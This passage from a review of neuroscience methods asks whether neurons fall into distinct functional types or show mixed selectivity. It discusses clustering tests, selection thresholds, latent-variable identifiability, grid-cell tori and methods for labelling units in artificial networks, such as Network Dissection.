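The agreement also depends on the candidate variables. Suppose a population contains one group of neurons that follows the value of offer A and another that follows the value of offer B. The two values vary independently and by the same amount. If the researcher sorts these neurons by whether they follow the sum or the difference of the values, a neuron that follows A will correlate equally well with both (0.71). Its assignment then depends on noise, and the agreement falls to about zero even though the groups are real. The researcher can therefore use the agreement to compare lists of variables, but low agreement for one list doesn't show that the population lacks groups.

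Onken and colleagues found that the monkeys' orbitofrontal neurons fell into distinct groups, which encoded the value of individual offers, the value of the chosen offer and which option the monkey chose.

In *Robust mixture modeling reveals category-free selectivity in reward region neuronal ensembles* (2017), Blanchard, Piantadosi and Hayden studied several cortical and striatal regions during similar economic choices. They modelled each population as a mixture of response types and inferred the number of types from the data. In every dataset they found only two clusters, one of which contained all the neurons that responded to the task variables of interest.

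They call this result category-free because the responsive neurons did not divide any further. But researchers who tested only whether the whole population had clusters would have found that it did. Including or excluding unresponsive neurons can therefore change the conclusion.

### Groups of mixed neurons

Hocker, Brody and colleagues (2021), in *Subpopulations of neurons in lOFC encode previous and current rewards at time of choice*, found groups that did not correspond to single variables. Their rats chose between a guaranteed water reward and an uncertain one. Flashes of light indicated the probability of each reward, and the rate of clicks indicated its size. The team clustered 659 neurons from the lateral orbitofrontal cortex in two ways: by how each neuron's average activity changed during a trial, and by its 19 average firing rates for different choices, outcomes, offer values and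 reward sizes.

Both methods produced five clusters, and PAIRS also showed that the neurons were more tightly packed than in an unclustered population. Yet every cluster encoded the rat's choice, whether it had just received a reward and what had happened on the previous trial. The clusters all encoded the size and probability of the offers only weakly. Kaufman and colleagues note that every variable could be decoded from every cluster, so finding clusters does not rule out mixed selectivity.

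The clusters still differed in when they carried information. Only one cluster encoded the previous trial's outcome just before the rat chose, and its activity resembled that of the striatum-projecting neurons in Hirokawa and colleagues' experiment. Hocker and colleagues suggest that this cluster combines past and present outcomes to guide learning.

Osako, Buschman and Sur (2025), in *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations*, applied ePAIRS to a memory task. Mice heard two tones, each high or low, with a one-second delay between them. After another one-second delay, they had to lick if the tones matched. The team recorded 515 neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex and 241 in the posterior parietal cortex. Each neuron's profile had 16 numbers, which were its responses to the four pairs of tones in four periods of the trial.

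Both populations differed from the elliptical null (p < 0.001), but their activity before the first tone did not. The team then fitted mixtures of Gaussians and chose the number of clusters with a criterion that penalises complexity. This gave four clusters in prefrontal cortex and three in parietal cortex. Within most clusters, neurons also fluctuated together more than neurons from different clusters did, which further supports the grouping.

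One cluster of prefrontal neurons distinguished high from low tones during the first delay and licking from not licking during the second. These neurons are mixed if the variables are tone and choice. Osako and colleagues instead describe them as maintaining memories, whatever their content. The mouse has to remember a tone in the first delay and a planned response in the second, so the neurons look pure if the variable is the current content of memory. The clustering doesn't settle which description is better.

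The number of clusters is less certain than their existence. Király and Hangya (2022), in *Navigating the Statistical Minefield of Model Selection and Clustering in Neuroscience*, warn that analyses often depend on an unstated choice of model. A Gaussian mixture model assumes that each type has a bell-shaped distribution. If a single type has a curved or lopsided distribution, the best fit may split it into two or three clusters.

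### Recoding the profiles

If researchers build profiles from average rates in each condition, relabelling the conditions changes nothing. Profiles built from regression coefficients do depend on the variables, and even a change of units alters the angles. Suppose three neurons respond to amounts of juice A and juice B. Measured per drop, their effects are (4, 0) for the first neuron, (3, 3) for the second and (0, 4) for the third. Now change only the unit for juice B:

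| Unit for juice B | Effects of the second neuron | Angle to the first neuron | Angle to the third neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a drop | (3, 1.5) | 27° | 63° |
| One drop | (3, 3) | 45° | 45° |
| Two drops | (3, 6) | 63° | 27° |

Changing the unit changes the second neuron's nearest neighbour from the first neuron to the third. Switching to the sum and difference of the two amounts is harmless, because it only reflects the cloud of profiles and shrinks it equally in all directions. But if we describe each offer by the total amount of juice and the amount of juice B, the angle between the first and third neurons grows from 90 to 135 degrees.

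Because these changes are linear and invertible, they can rotate, stretch and skew a cloud of profiles, but they cannot close a gap between two groups or open one in a continuous cloud. They also preserve the Mahalanobis distance, one of the measures Hocker and colleagues used. This is the distance from a profile to a group's centre, in units of the group's own spread. If two groups are 4 units apart and each has a standard deviation of 1, doubling the scale puts them 8 units apart with standard deviations of 2, so they overlap as much as before.

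The elliptical null depends less on the choice of units than the round null does. A round cloud becomes an ellipse when we change the units, so a round null can be right in one unit and wrong in another. The elliptical null stretches with the data, although the p-value can still change because the angles do. Researchers can remove this remaining dependence by rescaling the cloud until it varies equally in every direction. Any two linear descriptions then differ only by a rotation or reflection, which leaves all angles the same. However, rescaling also magnifies directions that contain mostly noise.

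Leaving out a variable does more damage because that change is not invertible. In the earlier example of a mouse smelling fruit, the match neuron has no main effect of breath or fruit. If the profile contains only those two effects, every match neuron lies at the origin. A distinct group of match neurons would then look like unresponsive neurons, and many researchers would discard them before testing for types.

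### Noise and the number of dimensions

A failure to find groups is informative only if the test would probably have found them had they existed. Suppose half of the neurons ignore reward size, while the other half fire 4 spikes per second faster for two drops than for one. If single-trial rates have a standard deviation of 5 spikes per second, a two-by-two experiment with $n$ trials per condition estimates each neuron's reward effect with a standard error of $5/\sqrt{n}$ spikes per second.

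Two equally common, equally wide bell curves produce separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. With 5 trials per condition, the standard error is 2.2 and the two types are 1.8 standard errors apart, so a histogram of the estimates would have one peak and the population would seem to have no distinct types. With 40 trials, the types are 5 standard errors apart and the histogram would have two clear peaks.

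Profiles with more numbers can make the problem worse. Suppose the members of a type share an underlying profile, a vector of length 1, and each number in a member's profile also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. In two dimensions, two members of the type are typically about 29 degrees apart. In 16 dimensions, if the extra numbers add only noise, they are about 78 degrees apart. Unrelated neurons there are 90 degrees apart on average, give or take 15, so a neuron's nearest neighbour may well belong to another type.

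Kaufman and colleagues warn that tests lose power quickly as the number of dimensions increases. They recommend a power analysis, in which researchers simulate populations with known groups and count how often the test detects them. ePAIRS detected structure in Osako and colleagues' data despite its 16 dimensions, so this warning applies mainly to negative results.

Measures of cluster quality can fail too. The silhouette score compares each neuron's distance from members of its own cluster ($a$) with its distance from the nearest other cluster ($b$), usually as $(b-a)/\max(a,b)$. Distances of 2 and 8 give 0.75, while 5 and 6 give 0.17. Hocker and colleagues found the score inconclusive for their recordings. They then made artificial data with five clusters and similar statistics, and the score indicated only two. The gap statistic, which they had used to choose five, also undercounted the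 clusters, but by less.

### How inclusion thresholds can create types

Researchers usually exclude neurons that don't respond to the task, since their profiles are mostly noise. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* describes a typical rule. The analysis started with 1,526 neurons from two monkeys and kept those whose activity differed between trial types at p < 0.01 in at least one of seven time windows. If the windows were independent, about 7% of unresponsive neurons would pass by chance. This rule doesn't directly favour pure neurons, because any difference between trial types is enough to pass.

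A rule that requires a close fit to one variable is riskier. Suppose neurons respond to two independent variables with equal variance, and their profiles point in every direction equally often. There are no types. For each neuron, let $R^2$ be the share of its variation that one variable explains, and subtract the second variable's $R^2$ from the first's. If $\theta$ is the angle between the neuron's profile and the first variable's axis, the difference is

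$$\Delta R^2 = \cos^2\theta - \sin^2\theta = \cos 2\theta.$$

If we keep only neurons for which one variable explains more than 90% of the variation, we are left with the 41% that point within 18.4 degrees of an axis. All of them have differences above 0.8 or below −0.8, so the histogram has two clumps and an empty middle. The threshold has made a population without categories look like it contains specialists. Even without the threshold, half of the neurons would have differences above 0.71 or below −0.71, because the cosine changes slowly near its extremes.

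In *A neural circuit framework for economic choice*, Battista, Padoa-Schioppa and Wang (2026) trained 20 artificial networks to choose between goods that varied in quantity and probability. Most task-responsive units had mixed selectivity. But when the researchers used a stringent criterion to isolate strongly selective "expert" units, the distribution of $\Delta R^2$ became clearly bimodal, and they concluded that these units encoded single variables categorically.

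Each expert unit may well follow one variable closely. But finding two clumps after selecting units is weak evidence that the network contains separate types. A better test would be to apply the same selection criterion to a simulated population without distinct types, then check whether the network's clumps are larger or more distinct than those in the simulation.

Neurons can also be selected before any analysis. The Transmitter's *Most neurons in mouse cortex defy functional categories* reports an argument by Liam Paninski, a statistician at Columbia University, that a single electrode lowered into the brain can miss quieter neurons that respond to a range of stimuli. Newer probes that record many neurons at once have made such neurons more apparent.

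### Comparing 43 regions in one task

Different teams have studied different animals, brain areas and tasks, which makes it hard to isolate the cause of the disagreement. *Rarely categorical, always high-dimensional* (Posani, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addressed this by comparing 43 regions of mouse cortex in a single task. The recordings came from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of many research groups. Mice turned a wheel to bring a visual stimulus to the centre of a screen and received water if they were correct. In each block of trials analysed, the stimulus appeared on one side 80% of the time.

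The team fitted a regression to 13,733 neurons using eight variables: the block, the stimulus's side and contrast, the mouse's choice and its outcome, and the movements of the wheel, whiskers and tongue. Including the movements reduced the risk that leaving one out would make neurons falsely appear to form a group. The team summed each neuron's coefficients over time to get an eight-number profile, and excluded neurons whose fit fell below a threshold. Other thresholds gave similar results.

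For each region, they clustered the profiles, calculated the silhouette score, and repeated the procedure on simulated Gaussian data with the same mean and covariance. This null distribution is elliptical, like the one ePAIRS uses. Only primary sensory areas had significant clusters, and *Weakly structured selectivity and high-dimensional representations across the cortical hierarchy* (2025), a conference abstract on the analysis, describes even those as weak.

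But when the team pooled neurons from the whole cortex, they found groups. Posani and colleagues conclude that whether neurons form distinct types depends on scale, because different regions favour different profiles but few contain distinct types. A researcher who unknowingly pools neurons from two such regions could therefore find types that exist in neither region.

Posani and colleagues also found that regions with more clustering tended to have lower-dimensional activity. If every neuron belonged to one of three types with identical profiles, for example, the population's activity could span at most three dimensions, however many neurons it had. Still, in every region, linear readouts could separate more than 90% of the tested groupings of conditions, so weak clustering limited flexibility only slightly.

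The study has weaknesses as evidence that neurons lack distinct types. It averaged about 320 neurons per region before exclusions, so it had less power within regions than across the whole cortex. It also relied on the silhouette score, which had missed clusters in Hocker and colleagues' artificial data. Comparing the score with a null reduces this problem, and the method did detect clusters in sensory areas, but it could have missed subtler types elsewhere.

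### Area, task or variables?

Brain area alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Raposo and colleagues found no types in the parietal cortex of rats, but Osako and colleagues found clusters in the parietal cortex of mice. Several studies found types in orbitofrontal cortex, but Posani and colleagues found no distinct types in the orbitofrontal areas they studied.

The task more plausibly explains the orbitofrontal results. Hirokawa and colleagues varied reward size and how confident the rats could be, and Onken and colleagues varied the value of both offers. Posani and colleagues did not include reward size among their variables. If orbitofrontal neurons specialise in different aspects of value, a task in which value hardly varies would not reveal it. *Upending Decades of Debate, Scientists Discover Most Neurons are Jacks-of-All-Trades*, the Zuckerman Institute's announcement of the study's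 2026 publication in *Nature*, says the team wants to test whether neurons behave more like specialists in some tasks than in others.

The task can't explain all of the disagreement, because Blanchard and colleagues also used economic choices and found no types among responsive neurons. The profiles matter too. When Hocker and colleagues clustered the same neurons from the same sessions in two ways, only two of the five clusters kept most of their members, with overlaps of 66% and 70%. Running all the tests on all the datasets with matched profiles and thresholds would show how much of the disagreement comes from the analysis, but nobody has done this yet.

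Some conclusions about a circuit hold whether or not its neurons fall into distinct types. In *The Laminar Organization of a Decision Circuit in Orbitofrontal Cortex*, Livi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reanalysed recordings from mice in which different layers of orbitofrontal cortex favoured different decision variables. Their original analysis had assigned each neuron a single variable. The new one used a regression that allowed each neuron several variables but kept the number as small as possible. They concluded that the organisation of the layers did not depend on how individual neurons encoded the variables.

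## Finding variables from the neural activity itself

If a neuron's label depends on the researcher's choice of variables, it would help if the recordings could make that choice instead. Several methods attempt this, and they differ in how much the experimenter still has to provide:

| Method | What the experimenter provides | What the data provide |
|---|---|---|
| Demixed principal component analysis | The task variables and their value on every trial | Directions in the activity that follow each variable |
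| Testing every balanced split | The conditions, without variables | The ways of dividing the conditions that stand out |
| Manifold methods | A set of neurons and a period of recording | The shape of the activity |

### Separating variables that already have names

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which a population's activity varies most, then the direction at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variance, and so on. It ignores the task, so its components are often as mixed as the neurons. Suppose pitch ($p$) and context ($c$) are each −1 or +1, and two neurons fire at

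$$r_1 = 10 + 4p + 2c, \qquad r_2 = 10 + 2p + 4c.$$

The first component follows $r_1 + r_2 = 20 + 6p + 6c$ and the second follows $r_1 - r_2 = 2p - 2c$, so both mix pitch with context.

*Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (Kobak, Brendel and colleagues, 2016) describes a version of PCA that uses the labels. It divides the activity into parts due to each variable and to their interactions, much as an ANOVA does, and then looks for directions that can reconstruct each part. In the example, $2r_1 - r_2 = 10 + 6p$ depends only on pitch and $2r_2 - r_1 = 10 + 6c$ depends only on context.

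The method uses one axis to read out a variable and another to reconstruct the activity. Here the readout axis for pitch is (2, −1), which cancels the effect of context, but a change of pitch moves the population activity along (2, 1). *Neuronal population representation of human emotional memory* explains that the two axes let the method separate the variables while preserving the geometry of the data, which older methods for separating variables distort.

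The resulting components are pure for the variables the analyst chose, but this doesn't show that those variables are the right ones. If the analyst had chosen context and the product $x = pc$ instead, the same direction $2r_1 - r_2$ would count as an interaction, because $p = cx$. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information* describes the method as capturing variance from "predefined sources of variability", which in that experiment were the task, the target's location and their interaction.

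### Testing every balanced split

A less demanding approach keeps the conditions but drops the variables. It considers every way of dividing the conditions into two equal halves and asks which divisions the population represents. Four conditions, made from two two-valued variables $A$ and $B$, have only three such splits:

| Split | $A{+}, B{+}$ | $A{+}, B{-}$ | $A{-}, B{+}$ | $A{-}, B{-}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
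| $A$ | Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2 |
| $B$ | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| Exclusive-or | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 2 | Group 1 |

The search treats all three alike, so it doesn't matter which two the experimenter regards as basic. Eight conditions have $\tfrac{1}{2}\binom{8}{4} = 35$ balanced splits, and Wójcik and colleagues averaged their decoding accuracy over all of them. If the conditions combine colour, shape and width, seven of the 35 splits are the three variables, their three pairwise exclusive-ors and the exclusive-or of all three. The other 28 include rules such as "blue if the shape is wide, square if it is narrow".

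Decoding alone often cannot single out one split, because a linear readout can decode all three if the population's four responses form a tetrahedron. Researchers therefore also use the generalisation test from the gaze experiment. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* gives the example of a readout that learns to tell triangles from circles using only red stimuli and is then tested on blue ones.

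We can use this test to choose between shape and the exclusive-or. Both variables split the red stimuli in the same way, so the labels used to train the readout fit both. Suppose shape moves the population by $\pm\alpha$ along one axis and the exclusive-or moves it by $\pm\gamma$ along a perpendicular axis. If the readout weights each neuron by the difference between its two red responses, its output for a blue triangle minus its output for a blue circle is $4(\alpha^2 - \gamma^2)$. With $\alpha = 3$ and $\gamma = 1$, this difference is 32, so the readout follows shape. With the values swapped, it is −32, so the readout follows the exclusive-or and gets every blue shape wrong.

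The data can therefore favour one list of variables over another for the population as a whole, but this does not establish whether individual neurons are mixed or pure. Neurons that each mix shape and colour linearly can produce the same square of four responses as neurons that are each pure for shape or colour.

An abstract from the *28th Annual Computational Neuroscience Meeting* (2019) reports geometries that allow this kind of generalisation for several variables at once. The recordings came from the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex and hippocampus of monkeys doing a task whose rules repeatedly reversed.

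The search becomes unwieldy as the number of conditions grows. Sixteen conditions have 6,435 balanced splits, and the 24 conditions of the object sequence experiment have 1,352,078. With that many splits, many will stand out by chance. The search also misses unbalanced variables, such as "banana after banana breath" in the earlier mouse example, which is true in only one of the four conditions, and it cannot find a variable that the experimenter never changed.

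### Rings and doughnuts

Manifold methods treat the population's activity at each moment as a point and study the shape the points form, called a manifold. They don't require the data to be divided into conditions.

The simplest successful example involves head-direction cells, each of which fires when the animal faces a particular direction. *Revealing neural correlates of behavior without behavioral measurements* analysed recordings of these cells from the thalamus and postsubiculum of mice. When the population's activity at each moment was plotted as a point, the points formed a ring. This happened both while the mice foraged and during rapid-eye-movement (REM) sleep, when the activity no longer follows the direction of the head. *Local origin of excitatory–inhibitory tuning equivalence in a cortical network* used each moment's position on the ring as a "virtual" head direction. Tuning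 curves based on these positions matched those based on the animal's real head direction.

Researchers still need some behavioural data to tell which point on a ring means north and which way round is clockwise. They also can't tell from the ring alone what produced it. *Evaluating State Space Discovery by Persistent Cohomology in the Spatial Representation System* notes that a circular input, such as the orientation of a visual stimulus, can impose a ring, but the network can also generate one internally.

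In *Toroidal topology of population activity in grid cells*, Gardner, Hermansen and colleagues (2022) tested whether the activity of grid cells lies on a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface. They recorded 7,671 units in and around the entorhinal cortex of three rats and identified six modules, which are groups of grid cells with similar spacing and orientation. For each module, they reduced the activity to six dimensions with PCA and applied persistent cohomology, a method for counting the holes in a shape.

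Persistent cohomology places a ball around every point and enlarges the balls until they overlap. Holes appear and disappear as the balls merge. Short-lived holes are probably accidents of sampling, while long-lasting ones reflect the overall shape. A torus has one connected piece, two circular holes (one around the tube and one around the ring) and one enclosed cavity. All six modules showed this pattern while the rats foraged in an open arena, and the features lasted longer than any in 1,000 shuffled versions of the data.

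*Modeled grid cells aligned by a flexible attractor* points out that researchers expect a torus from the symmetry of grid cells' firing maps. If every cell's map repeats in two directions with the same spacing, the population's activity does too, which gives it the shape of a torus. The animal's position could therefore have produced the torus seen in the arena. The sleep recordings are better evidence that the network generates it. Gardner and colleagues found the torus in five modules during REM sleep and four during slow-wave sleep, and individual cells kept roughly the same positions on it.

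The researchers also used behavioural labels to choose neurons before they searched for a torus. They identified grid cells from maps of where the cells fired in the arena, and excluded those that were also tuned to head direction. When they later analysed a class of cells that included most of the direction-tuned ones, they found a ring corresponding to head direction. The choice of neurons therefore partly determined which variable they found.

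*Uncovering 2-D toroidal representations in grid cell ensemble activity during 1-D behavior* later found the torus during less varied behaviour, in mice running on a wheel with their heads fixed in place. In *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology*, di Sarra, Jha and Roudi (2025) concluded from real data and a simple model that neural oscillations play a key role in making the torus appear. An analyst who finds a torus therefore can't assume that position alone explains it.

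Even after we find the torus, whether grid cells are pure or mixed still depends on how we describe position on it. Most of the cells fired at a single location on the torus, so they are pure if the variable is position. If we describe that position by two angles, the same cells are nonlinear mixed, because they fire only when both angles have particular values. We could also choose different angles, since $\theta_1 + \theta_2$ and $\theta_2$ locate every point on a torus if $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ do.

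### One decision variable for many neurons

In *The dynamics and geometry of choice in the premotor cortex*, Genkin, Shenoy and colleagues (2025) inferred a hidden variable together with every neuron's tuning to it. Two monkeys saw a checkerboard of red and green squares and touched a target to report which colour was more common. The average firing rates of neurons in premotor cortex followed very different time courses, which might suggest that the neurons encoded different things.

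The team's model assumes a single hidden variable $x$ that moves between −1 and 1 until it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each choice. It changes according to

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = -D\,\frac{d\Phi}{dx} + \sqrt{2D}\,\xi(t),$$

where $\Phi$ is a landscape that pushes $x$ downhill, $\xi$ is random noise and $D$ sets the noise's strength. Each neuron $i$ fires at a rate $f_i(x)$. The researchers fitted the landscape and all the tuning curves to the spikes, and allowed both to take any smooth shape.

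An invented neuron shows what this does to the labels. Suppose it fires at 5 spikes per second when $x$ is −1, at 15 when $x$ is 0 and at 10 when $x$ is 1. If every trial starts at 0 and ends at −1 or 1, an experimenter who analyses choice and time finds:

| | Left choice | Right choice |
|---|---|---|
| Start of trial | 15 | 15 |
| End of trial | 5 | 10 |

The interaction contrast is 5, so the neuron is nonlinearly mixed for choice and time. But it is pure for $x$, because its rate depends only on $x$.

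The evidence for a shared variable is fairly strong. A model in which all the neurons in a session followed the same $x$ explained their activity about as well as models that gave each neuron its own. In one monkey, $x$ inferred from the other neurons also predicted a neuron's spikes better than that neuron's own trial-averaged rate did, though this advantage wasn't significant in the second monkey (p = 0.07). Although the model was fit without the monkeys' choices, the boundary that $x$ reached predicted those choices more accurately than a decoder trained directly on them did, with median accuracies of 89.9% and 73.2% (chance is 50%).

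Still, the variable depended on more than the neural activity. The researchers fixed the number of hidden variables at one and kept only neurons whose choice selectivity was above the median for each monkey. The fit also used each trial's stimulus condition, which included the correct side. The result is good evidence that one variable can describe many choice-selective premotor neurons, but weaker evidence that it describes premotor cortex as a whole.

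The number of variables also depends on the shapes allowed for the tuning curves. With straight-line tuning, no single variable running from −1 through 0 to 1 could make the invented neuron fire at 5, 15 and 10, so a linear method would add a second variable. Genkin and colleagues found that straight-line tuning fitted their recordings significantly worse. Curved tuning would also let us stretch $x$ unevenly and adjust every tuning curve to compensate. The assumption that the noise has the same strength everywhere prevents this, because uneven stretching would make the noise stronger in some places than others.

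### Why the axes can remain undetermined

Suppose a population's activity, measured from its average, is

$$r = Wz,$$

where $z$ is a list of hidden variables and $W$ contains each neuron's weights on them. If the variables are uncorrelated bell curves with equal variance, we can replace them with any rotation $Qz$ and get the same activity:

$$r = Wz = (WQ^{\mathsf T})(Qz).$$

The rotated variables also follow bell curves with equal variance and are uncorrelated. Averages, variances and correlations completely determine the joint distribution of such variables, so no amount of data from this population could distinguish the two descriptions.

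This ambiguity can change how a neuron is labeled. Neurons that are pure for $z_1$ or $z_2$ become linear mixed if we use $u = (z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ instead, as with the sums and differences of offers discussed earlier.

Additional assumptions can determine the axes, but not the variables' order, sign or scale. One such assumption is that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are independent and don't follow bell curves. Then $u$ and $v$ are not independent, as in the earlier example of offers worth −1 or +1, so independent component analysis, which searches for independent directions, would choose $z_1$ and $z_2$.

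Sparsity can also be used to choose the axes. If each variable is usually zero and the two are rarely active together, most nonzero points lie on one of the original axes, while the rotated description needs two nonzero values for each of them. Researchers who analyze artificial networks use the same idea when they learn sparse dictionaries.

Changes over time can help distinguish the original variables from the rotated ones, even when they all follow bell curves. Suppose $z_1$ changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one moment and the next, while $z_2$ changes quickly, with a correlation of 0.1. The correlation between $u$ now and $v$ a moment later is then $(0.9 - 0.1)/2 = 0.4$, so the rotated variables predict each other's next value, while the original variables don't. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ changed at the same speed, this correlation would be zero and the two pairs could not be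 told apart this way.

These solutions assume that the hidden variables combine linearly. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) proved that in the general case, where the data may depend nonlinearly on independent variables, a network cannot recover those variables without assumptions about both the models and the data.

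Independence is no longer enough to identify the variables. We can stretch each variable until it follows the same bell curve, rotate the results and then undo the stretching. The new variables are independent and have the same distributions as the old ones, but each depends on several old variables. A sufficiently flexible model can generate the same data from either set.

The theorem doesn't rule out success with suitable assumptions. But after training more than 12,000 models, Locatello and colleagues concluded that researchers seemingly can't identify the well-disentangled ones without labels. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that different measures of disentanglement don't always agree.

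### When pure neurons are the best solution

Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, ask when a network trained to classify inputs recovers the hidden variables behind them. They prove that if the network has enough units, the part of its activity used for classification is a linear function of those variables in every optimal solution, but the units can still mix the variables in any proportions.

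Two further constraints can make each unit pure. The units' activity can't be negative, and among equally good solutions, the network ends up with the one that uses the least energy. Suppose the hidden variables are also never negative and often close to zero, as in the exponential distributions that Zhou and Klindt assume. A rotation would then make some activity negative, so the first constraint rules it out. Mixtures with only positive weights would use more energy, so the second constraint rules them out.

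To see why, let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be independent exponential variables, each with mean 1 and variance 1. A unit with activity $z_1$ has a mean squared activity of 2. A unit with activity $0.8z_1 + 0.6z_2$ has the same variance but a mean of 1.4, so its mean squared activity is $1 + 1.4^2 = 2.96$. The mixed unit needs more activity to produce the same variation because the positive means of its two components add up.

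In Zhou and Klindt's simulations, units became pure only when both the hidden variables and the units' activity were non-negative. The proof also requires exactly as many units as hidden variables, which is unlikely in a brain area. Moderate violations of several other assumptions had little effect, but allowing negative hidden variables made the units much less pure.

### Comparing learned variables with face neurons

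With all of these methods, researchers choose assumptions instead of variables. They can sometimes test the assumptions, but predicting held-out activity isn't enough to determine the axes, because every rotation of the hidden variables predicts it equally well. A better test is to compare individual neurons with individual learned variables.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, did this for a region of macaque cortex that responds to faces, using recordings of 159 neurons from two monkeys viewing 2,100 faces. They trained a β-VAE, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers and then reconstructs the image from them. Training balances accurate reconstruction against a penalty, weighted by β, that grows as the distributions of those numbers depart from independent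 bell curves.

The team trained 400 of these networks and kept the 51 with the most disentangled units, according to a score that did not use the neural data. It then measured alignment, the extent to which a single network unit could explain each neuron's responses. The networks aligned with the neurons about as well as similarly sized subsets of the neurons aligned with the whole population. Every alternative model aligned less well, including a hand-built model of faces and networks trained to recognise people. Across all 400 networks, more disentangled ones aligned better with the neurons (a correlation of 0.96).

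The researchers named the units afterwards by varying one at a time and asking 300 people to describe how the reconstructed face changed, choosing from 17 labels such as age, gender and smiling. On average, 32.1% chose the most popular label for a unit, compared with 11.8% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 10.9% to 70.5%, so some units had a much clearer meaning than others. For some units, people split their votes between related labels, such as gender and hair length.

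To test whether the neurons' own axes were special, Higgins and colleagues replaced the neurons with random weighted sums of all 159. Alignment fell sharply, as expected if the original neurons were closer to pure for the learned variables. However, the weights were all positive, which makes the sums resemble one another. Any two sums would have a correlation of about 0.64 even if the original neurons were uncorrelated. A rotation would be a fairer comparison because it would keep uncorrelated neurons uncorrelated.

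The agreement is still informative because the network learned its variables from images, without access to the neurons. The penalty favours bell curves that look the same after any rotation, so it can't explain the agreement on its own. The preferred axes must come from other parts of the model or from the faces, and they probably depend on the separate noise that this type of model usually adds to each unit.

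The match was also incomplete. Only about 10% of neurons had a single unit that explained more than half as much variance as all 50 units of the best alternative model. *Disentangled deep generative models reveal coding principles of the human face processing network* used a related model and found that its dimensions didn't seem to capture fine details, such as the relative position and size of the eyes or nose. Earlier work had found that face regions in primates encode such details.

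Zhou and Klindt tried another test. They reasoned that if two systems have recovered the same variables, the easily interpretable neurons in one should have close counterparts in the other. This held for all twelve comparisons between four artificial vision networks. They also compared 110 neurons from one macaque's inferotemporal cortex with 58 from another's, using responses to the same 3,200 images. The correlations between a neuron's interpretability and the closeness of its best match were 0.158 in one direction and 0.135 in the other, and neither was statistically significant. With so few neurons recorded, the electrodes may have missed many counterparts.

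## Labelling the units of artificial networks

After finding a variable in neural activity, researchers still have to name it. Higgins and colleagues asked 300 people to name the variables their network had learned from faces, but researchers who study artificial networks often have thousands of units to name. They usually run the network on a collection of inputs, the probe set, and look for a word or phrase that describes the inputs a unit responds to. The label depends on the probe set, the possible labels, and the person or program that chooses among them.

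### The overlap score

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the matching for image networks. Their probe set combined several collections of images that people had labelled with about 1,200 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and scenes. Most of the labels applied to individual pixels. For each unit, the program marks the places in the images where the unit's activation is in its top 0.5%. It then compares the marked pixels, $M$, with the pixels that people labelled with a concept, $L$:

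$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|}.$$

This score, called intersection over union, is 1 if the two sets of pixels coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. The unit's label is the concept with the highest score, provided that score exceeds 0.04. This cut-off is stricter than it seems. If a unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers 10%, the score can't exceed 0.05, even if every active pixel belongs to the concept.

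An invented example with whole images shows how the label can change. Suppose a unit fires on 40 of 50 dogs, 40 of 50 wolves and nothing else. For "dog", the intersection is 40 and the union is 90, which is all 50 dogs plus the 40 wolves that activate the unit.

| Probe set | "Dog" | "Wolf" | "Canid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs, wolves and other things | 40/90 = 0.44 | 40/90 = 0.44 | 80/100 = 0.80 |
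| The same without wolves | 40/50 = 0.80 | – | 40/50 = 0.80 |

A unit that responds to dogs and wolves looks polysemantic if the vocabulary lacks the word "canid", because "dog" and "wolf" are equally good labels. If the probe set lacks wolves, the same unit looks like a dog unit. "Canid" then scores just as well as "dog", and adding more pictures of dogs would never separate the two labels.

Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit will score badly if it matches a concept missing from their probe set. They also removed 29 words they considered too general, such as "machine" for a car. This keeps labels informative, but some units may respond to exactly the broad categories it excludes. A person and a program can also give the same unit different but reasonable labels, as when the program assigned "crosswalk" to a unit that a person had labelled "horizontal lines".

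Bau and colleagues rotated the activity of a layer with 256 units, which preserves all its information, and labelled the rotated units in the same way. The number of distinct concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%, which indicates that the labels were not arbitrary and that the network's own units matched this vocabulary unusually well.

### Changing the images

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, tested how the probe set affects labels by labelling the same units twice. They applied Network Dissection to a scene-recognition network, once with the ADE20k image collection and once with Pascal. Of the 123 units that received a label from both, 60 received very different ones. One unit was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Another was labelled "washer" with one and "bicycle" with the other. It might respond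 to large circles, which neither vocabulary of objects and parts could name.

Counting such changes requires a judgment about which labels are similar. The paper's supplement gives 69 very different pairs instead of 60, and its list includes two units labelled "car" with one collection and "bus" with the other. Someone who considered cars and buses similar might not count them.

Polysemantic units could explain the changes. The first unit, for example, might respond to both pool tables and horses. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore checked how well each label scored on the other collection. With seven exceptions, the scores were below 0.04, which they take as evidence against polysemanticity.

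This check is weaker than it looks, partly because the two datasets use different labels. The ADE20k label for a bus seems to be "autobus". All nine units in the list with the Pascal label "bus" score zero for "bus" on ADE20k, as we would expect if ADE20k lacked that label.

The score also depends on how common a concept is. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Suppose a unit fires on 80% of dog pictures and 10% of all others in both datasets. In 10,000 images with Pascal's share of dogs, its score for "dog" is 960/2,080, or 0.46. With ADE20k's share, it is 40/1,045, or 0.038, which is just below the cut-off.

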